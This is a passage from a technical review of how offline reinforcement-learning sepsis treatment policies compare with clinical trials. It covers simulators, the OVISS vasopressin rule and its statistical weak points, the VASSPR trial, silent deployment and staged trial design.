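Choudhary and colleagues built the ICU-Sepsis simulator largely by following the AI Clinician's procedure, with about 17,000 MIMIC-III stays and 716 states. They removed states in which every treatment was rare. In the remaining states, the simulator replaces the result of any rare treatment with the average result of the common ones. Five standard learning algorithms reached survival rates between 79% and 86%, compared with a best possible rate of 88%, and needed between 105,000 and 387,000 simulated stays to converge. An algorithm that does poorly after that many simulated stays is unlikely to do well with a few thousand hospital records.

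The substitution makes ICU-Sepsis a weak test of safety. Suppose clinicians use two treatments in some state, with survival rates of 80% and 70%, and a policy recommends an overdose that would kill half the patients. The simulator would give that policy a survival rate of 75%, the average of the two treatments' rates. Simulated stays under the clinicians' policy are also too short, averaging 9.2 steps compared with 13.3 in the records, although survival is nearly the same. The sudden endings that Ji and colleagues found in the AI Clinician's model may explain the difference.

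Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, take another approach. They combine simplified equations for the body's response to treatment with a neural network that corrects them, and fit a separate model to each of 770 patients from MIMIC-III. Six measurements change continuously in response to three treatments, and a policy can act at fixed intervals or choose when to act next. The reward is based on a smoothed SOFA score with a penalty for vasopressor use. The simulator reports safety separately, as the share of time with lactate below 4 mmol/L. For one learning algorithm, the results on 70 patients were:

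| Policy trained on | Timing of decisions | Average SOFA score | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training patients | Fixed | 7.96 | 89.2% |
| All training patients | Flexible | 7.45 | 89.4% |
| Similar patients | Fixed | 7.23 | 91.5% |
| Similar patients | Flexible | 7.16 | 88.4% |
| The same patient | Fixed | 6.41 | 97.5% |
| The same patient | Flexible | 6.20 | 96.0% |

Flexible timing lowered the SOFA score in every pair but reduced the time patients spent at safe lactate levels in two of the three. The differences are small and each policy came from a single training run, but they illustrate why a safety measure should be kept out of the reward. The last two rows show what perfect knowledge of a patient could achieve. No hospital could reproduce these results, because the policy trained on a model of the same patient it then treated.

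A second version of MedGym, for low blood pressure, shows that a safe average can hide dangerously low readings. Under one fixed-timing policy trained on all patients, mean arterial pressure (MAP) averaged 78, inside the target range of 65 to 80. But MAP was at or above 65 only 53% of the time, because high readings in some patients offset low ones in others.

Passing MedGym's tests would not show that a policy is safe for real patients. Each patient's model comes from one course of treatment, so its predictions for other doses are extrapolations, and any confounding in the records carries over into the simulation. For one example patient, the normalized prediction error was 0.31 for the model fitted to that patient's own record and 0.85 for the model of all patients. If the team normalized by the variance, as is usual, always predicting the patient's average would score 1. SOFA and lactate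 are proxies, and the sepsis results do not include survival.

### Could these checks reject a better treatment?

Several of these checks flag departures from ordinary practice, which may itself be wrong. A rule that every patient must have a MAP of at least 65 would have rejected the lower target in the 65 trial, although slightly fewer patients died with that target. Ji and colleagues' search for unusually aggressive advice would also flag advice that was better than ordinary practice. A policy that copied clinicians exactly would pass any comparison with practice but would not improve care.

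Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured how often doctors reject advice. They asked 38 intensive-care physicians to treat a mannequin in a simulated ward and showed them recommendations that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an AI system. A third of the recommendations called for extreme under- or overdosing. The physicians would have stopped 83% of these unsafe recommendations, and 92% would have been either stopped or referred to a senior colleague. But they would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

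If unsafe advice were rare, false alarms would outnumber correct stops. Suppose 2% of a policy's recommendations are unsafe, about the rate of hazardous decisions for the AI Clinician. Out of 1,000 recommendations, doctors who behaved as in the experiment would stop 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. Some of those 284 might have been better than the doctor's own plan. We can't tell how many from the experiment, because nobody knows the best dose for such patients.

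These checks are defensible as long as developers use them to screen for harm and not to rank policies. The AI Clinician made 7% fewer of the listed decisions than doctors did, but this does not show that it is safer, because some of the doctors' decisions had good reasons that the database does not record. Screening for harm also means treating a known hazard differently from an unfamiliar recommendation. Very high vasopressor doses in a patient whose blood pressure is already high need a specific justification before anyone gives them. A rare combination of ordinary doses needs more data, and may be worth testing in a trial if the reasoning behind it holds up.

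## How have offline findings compared with trials on patients?

Researchers have rarely tested a learned treatment policy on patients in a way that shows whether it helps. Zhao reviewed reinforcement learning across healthcare and found many policies but little evidence from their use. In acute care, researchers typically train a policy on one or two intensive-care databases, then report its estimated return or its agreement with clinicians. Zhao's narrative review doesn't count the policies that reached patients, but he considered prospective evaluations too few, and their outcomes too varied, to pool.

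Sometimes a trial tests the general direction of a policy's advice when nobody has tested the policy itself. The AI Clinician tends to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor, and the ARISE FLUIDS trial found no clear advantage to that approach. Doctors in the trial did not follow a computer's advice every four hours, so the AI Clinician's detailed recommendations could still be better than either strategy in the trial.

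For another sepsis drug, vasopressin, the offline study and the trial are much closer to each other.

### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

Vasopressin is a hormone that tightens blood vessels. In septic shock, doctors usually start with norepinephrine and add vasopressin if blood pressure stays too low, but they disagree about how long to wait. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to look for the best time to add vasopressin.

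The team derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, all in septic shock and already on norepinephrine. They divided up to 120 hours of each patient's record into one-hour steps. At each step the rule decides only whether to start vasopressin, a much simpler choice than the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, MAP, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose, each with a preset weight. The team evaluated the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

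In the external data, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. The rule would also have started vasopressin about an hour sooner and at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute (μg/kg/min) compared with 0.37.

The rule's expected reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval, 15 to 52). Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared patients hour by hour, according to whether their treatment agreed with the rule, and adjusted for recorded differences between them. Treatment that agreed with the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

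The paper reports an association and calls for randomized trials before bedside use. CHEST Physician quoted a stronger claim, that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier". The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis had not shown a significant reduction in deaths.

### Weak points in the offline estimate

The reward favours vasopressin. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, and these effects directly improve two parts of the reward. It can also improve the SOFA score, because the original version of the score, which the study cites, counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. A patient whose norepinephrine falls from 0.15 to 0.08 μg/kg/min after starting vasopressin goes from 4 points for circulation to 3, even if the heart and blood vessels are working no better. This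 can't be the whole explanation, since the rule also had a higher estimated value when the reward was hospital death alone. But when the team gave all parts of the reward equal weight, the result was no longer statistically significant.

Clinicians gave vasopressin to 2,362 patients who would also have received it under the rule, but only 338 of them started it in the same hour as they would have under the rule. If these counts refer to the 10,217 external patients, about 510 others never received vasopressin and would not have received it under the rule. Adding the two groups gives around 850 patients, or 8%, whose treatment matched the rule throughout.

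The 338 probably count for most of the estimate. Suppose clinicians have a 5% chance of starting vasopressin in any given hour, and the rule starts it in the fourth. A patient who matches gets a weight of

1 / (0.95³ × 0.05) ≈ 23

whereas a patient who correctly goes ten hours without it gets a weight of only 1/0.95¹⁰, or about 1.7. A database of 10,217 patients can therefore produce an estimate that depends mainly on a few hundred. In the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the confidence interval for the rule's advantage ran from −48 to 129.

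Hidden differences between patients are another concern. The data did not include the source of infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. The study reports an E-value of 1.46, the strength an unrecorded factor would need to explain away the odds ratio. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the formula uses the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio. With R = 1/√0.81 = 1.11,

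E = R + √( R × (R − 1) ) = 1.46

Applying the same formula to the upper confidence limit, 0.91, gives 1.27. An unrecorded factor associated with a 27% difference in both agreement with the rule and risk of death could therefore make the result compatible with no benefit. Delay in treating the source of infection could plausibly be such a factor.

Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest another such factor: early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring. When they added characteristics of the intensive care unit and hospital to the analysis of the largest external dataset, the odds ratio was 0.87, with a confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.01. They describe this as consistent with the main result, but the interval now includes 1, which would mean no effect. The result also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps, and when they reduced the discount factor from 0.99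 to 0.95, which moved the odds ratio to 0.91.

Before any trial reported results, these findings showed that the rule's estimated benefit depended on choices about the reward and time step that nobody could settle from the records. They did not prove that the rule was wrong.

### A trial of two thresholds

In October 2026, Peltan and colleagues published a trial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that compared starting vasopressin early with waiting. According to HealthDay (2026), it included 3,959 patients with septic shock. The lower-threshold strategy recommended vasopressin once the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine, while the higher-threshold strategy recommended it at 0.4 μg/kg/min.

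The trial, called VASSPR, randomized hospitals instead of individual patients. According to a University of Aberdeen summary, it used a cluster-crossover design, in which each hospital follows one strategy for a time and then switches to the other. Lasting differences between hospitals, such as how sick their patients usually are, therefore tend to cancel out. Doctors also don't have to follow different rules for patients in neighbouring beds. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho took part between February 2024 and July 2025, as Europa Press reported in *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026).

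The two strategies produced a clear difference in treatment, and the doses at which vasopressin started were close to those in OVISS:

| | Patients who start vasopressin | Median dose of other vasopressors before the start (μg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| OVISS, clinicians | 31% | 0.37 |
| OVISS, learned rule | 87% | 0.20 |
| Trial, higher threshold | 42.7% | 0.34 |
| Trial, lower threshold | 68.0% | 0.14 |

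The trial's percentages include only patients whose care was likely to differ between the strategies. Its doses are in norepinephrine equivalents, which count other vasopressors, while the OVISS doses are for norepinephrine alone. Even so, the higher threshold resembles what the OVISS clinicians did, and the lower one means starting vasopressin earlier than the learned rule typically would.

After 28 days, 31.8% of patients under the lower threshold had died, compared with 33.0% under the higher one. By a simple calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.1 percentage points fewer deaths under the lower threshold to 1.7 points more. This assumes that the percentages cover all 3,959 patients, that the two groups were equal in size, and that patients are independent. Patients at the same hospital tend to be alike, so an interval that accounts for the hospitals may be wider.

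Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with early vasopressin, but the investigators found no significant effect of this increase on patient outcomes. Peltan told Europa Press that doctors already knew vasopressin could raise blood pressure and needed to know when to add it. He concluded that it is safe to wait to see if a patient gets worse before starting a costly infusion.

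That advice is reasonable, but "safe" is slightly too strong a word given these figures. The interval does not quite rule out four fewer deaths per hundred patients, which would be a large benefit. A trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to confirm a difference as small as the 1.2 points observed.

The offline study also found that the odds of needing renal replacement therapy were less than half as high when care agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.47). In the trial, the median number of days without such therapy was 29 under both strategies. The medians could be equal even if the rule reduced the need for the therapy, because 29 is probably the maximum possible, and the median stays at the maximum as long as more than half the patients never need the therapy.

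### Does the trial refute the learned rule?

The trial tested two fixed thresholds, not the OVISS rule, which also depends on the time since shock began, the SOFA score and lactate. A quarter of the rule's vasopressin starts came at a norepinephrine dose of 0.08 μg/kg/min or less, and a quarter at 0.45 or more, so it would delay vasopressin in some patients well beyond either threshold. When the OVISS study was published, its senior author, Romain Pirracchio, told HospiMedica that no single rule fits every patient (*AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*).

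OVISS did not provide good evidence for starting vasopressin early in everyone. As a check, it evaluated a rule chosen because it was expected to have no effect, which started vasopressin in all patients two hours after the onset of shock. The odds ratio was 1.10 (95% confidence interval, 0.94 to 1.30). OVISS also tested three simple rules, all associated with more deaths than the clinicians' own decisions. Only one of these was based on norepinephrine, and it started vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 μg/kg/min, so OVISS had no direct comparison with a low threshold like the trial's.

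However, the rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, so it mostly tailors when they start it rather than whether they receive it. If its benefit came mainly from giving vasopressin to more patients and at lower norepinephrine doses, the trial should have shown some of that benefit.

The reduction in mortality that the trial should have shown depends on how many patients were treated differently under the two thresholds. An odds ratio of 0.81 applied to the trial's 33.0% mortality would give about 28.5%, or 4.5 fewer deaths per hundred patients. But many patients would have had the same treatment under either threshold. If the lower threshold led to an extra 25 in every hundred receiving vasopressin, and mortality fell by 4.5 points among only those patients, overall mortality would fall by 1.1 points. Patients who received vasopressin under both thresholds also started it earlier under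 the lower one, so the expected gain might be somewhat larger.

The observed difference of 1.2 points is therefore compatible with both the OVISS estimate and no effect. The trial makes it unlikely that a hospital could save more than about four lives per hundred patients simply by recommending vasopressin at a low dose. It also removes a common argument for believing the offline result, since the best direct evidence no longer suggests that earlier vasopressin clearly saves lives.

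The trial's data could provide a more direct test of the learned rule. Both strategies treat patients the same way until the dose first reaches 0.1 μg/kg/min, so researchers could apply the OVISS rule at that moment and separate the patients for whom it recommends starting vasopressin from those for whom it recommends waiting. If the rule is right, the lower threshold should reduce deaths in the first group and bring little benefit to the second. Because the hospitals' strategies were randomly assigned, unmeasured differences in severity should not systematically bias the comparison, although each group would be smaller than the whole trial and its estimate less precise.

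### When a prospective study measures something else

A study can involve real clinicians or patients without testing whether a policy improves health. The mannequin study by Festor and colleagues and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* both examined how clinicians respond to recommendations, not whether the AI Clinician's own advice helps patients. Such work is still necessary, because a policy can't help patients if clinicians ignore it.

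Outside intensive care, researchers more often randomize the treatment itself. Zhao describes micro-randomized trials of mobile health programs, in which each person is repeatedly randomized to receive a message or not. If 100 people each have five possible message times a day for six weeks, the trial contains 21,000 random decisions. With that many decisions, researchers can precisely estimate effects that appear quickly, such as whether a reminder leads to a walk in the next half hour. The design is much less suited to outcomes that take years or happen only once.

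Zhao notes that these trials often measure a short-term change in behaviour, which may not lead to lasting health benefits. Randomization can remove the bias from unrecorded confounding, but it does not reduce V − B, the error from using the wrong reward.

The same problem would arise with an insulin policy. Suppose a trial found that the policy raised the share of time patients' glucose was in a target range from 60% to 70%, but also raised the share below the range from 1% to 3%. The trial would be a success under a reward that counted only time in range, but the patients might be worse off, because low glucose can cause confusion, seizures and death. Reporting time below the range separately would reveal this danger, but only longer follow-up could show whether better average control prevented complications of diabetes.

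Proxies remain popular partly because trials that use them can be small. If the standard deviation of patients' average glucose is 3 mmol/L, a trial needs about 63 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 1.5 mmol/L. Detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 31% takes about 8,500 patients in each group. A small glucose trial can be a sensible early step if it isn't presented as evidence about survival.

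### Running a policy silently

A hospital can run a policy silently before doctors use it. The program reads current patients' records and stores its recommendations, but doctors do not see them, so care continues as usual. Zhao places this stage after retrospective testing and before limited use as decision support.

Silent running tests whether the program works with data as they arrive. An archive may list a blood result under the hour when a nurse took the sample, even though doctors received it an hour later. A program that relied on the result in the earlier hour would not yet have it at the bedside. The OVISS data carry a similar risk because the team averaged repeated measurements within each hour.

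Developers can also count how often the policy would advise a change. If the OVISS rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients in old records but only 60% of current ones, they would need to find out whether practice had changed, the patients were different or a data feed was broken. Safety rules are also easier to check at this stage, because a doctor can look at a surprising recommendation while the patient is still on the ward instead of reconstructing the case years later.

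During silent running, researchers can also ask doctors why they are or aren't giving a treatment and add the answers to the data, which they can't do with old records. If doctors withhold vasopressin from patients with a weak heart, for instance, the analysts can record the heart condition and include it in the state. A few hundred such answers would give them a better basis for choosing Γ, the assumed strength of unrecorded confounding.

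A silent study cannot measure the policy's benefit, however, because patients still receive the treatments their doctors choose. It does not show how those patients would have done under the policy. Patients may do better when their doctors happen to agree with the silent advice, but this is another observational comparison and may be confounded in the same way as before.

### From optional advice to a full trial

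The next stage is usually to show recommendations to some doctors, who remain free to reject them. Treatment then depends on both the program and the doctor, so the resulting policy can differ greatly from the one evaluated offline. Suppose the program recommends starting vasopressin every hour until the doctor accepts, and doctors have a 60% chance of accepting each time. After two recommendations, 84% of patients will have started, so the refusals mostly cause a short delay. But if doctors refuse for the same 40% of patients every time, those patients will never start.

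Zhao advises researchers to specify when doctors may override a policy and how the analysis will treat the overrides. Excluding patients whose doctors overrode the policy would bring back confounding by indication, since doctors may do so because of something they see at the bedside. In a randomized trial, analysts can avoid this by comparing everyone assigned to the policy with everyone assigned to usual care, whether or not doctors followed the policy.

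A pilot trial can establish whether advice changes treatment enough to justify a larger trial. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes such a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, with a planned enrolment of 300. Software in the hospital's electronic record randomly assigns patients to early or standard vasopressin, based on their norepinephrine dose. The pilot's main aim is to show that the software can create two groups that start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. If those doses barely differed, a later trial of thousands could find no benefit simply because both groups had received nearly the same care. With 150 patients in each group, the pilot itself could reliably detect only a very large difference in mortality, of about 15 percentage points.

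A full trial of the OVISS rule would need to compare it with both usual care and a simple norepinephrine threshold. If patients did better under the rule than under usual care, the reason might be its individual advice, earlier vasopressin in general, or the extra attention that any alert brings. The threshold group would help separate these explanations. A hospital would have good reason to prefer the more complex rule only if patients did better under it than under the threshold. The main outcomes should include survival, and follow-up should cover physical and mental function, which the OVISS records did not contain for survivors.

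A policy that succeeds in a trial may not stay effective, because patients and clinical practice change. Zhao therefore recommends that hospitals monitor outcomes, overrides and data quality after they adopt a policy. Adoption also makes later offline checks harder. If doctors follow the policy 98% of the time, new records contain few patients who received a different treatment, and those patients are probably unusual. To keep learning, a hospital may have to continue randomizing some decisions where doctors agree that either choice is acceptable.
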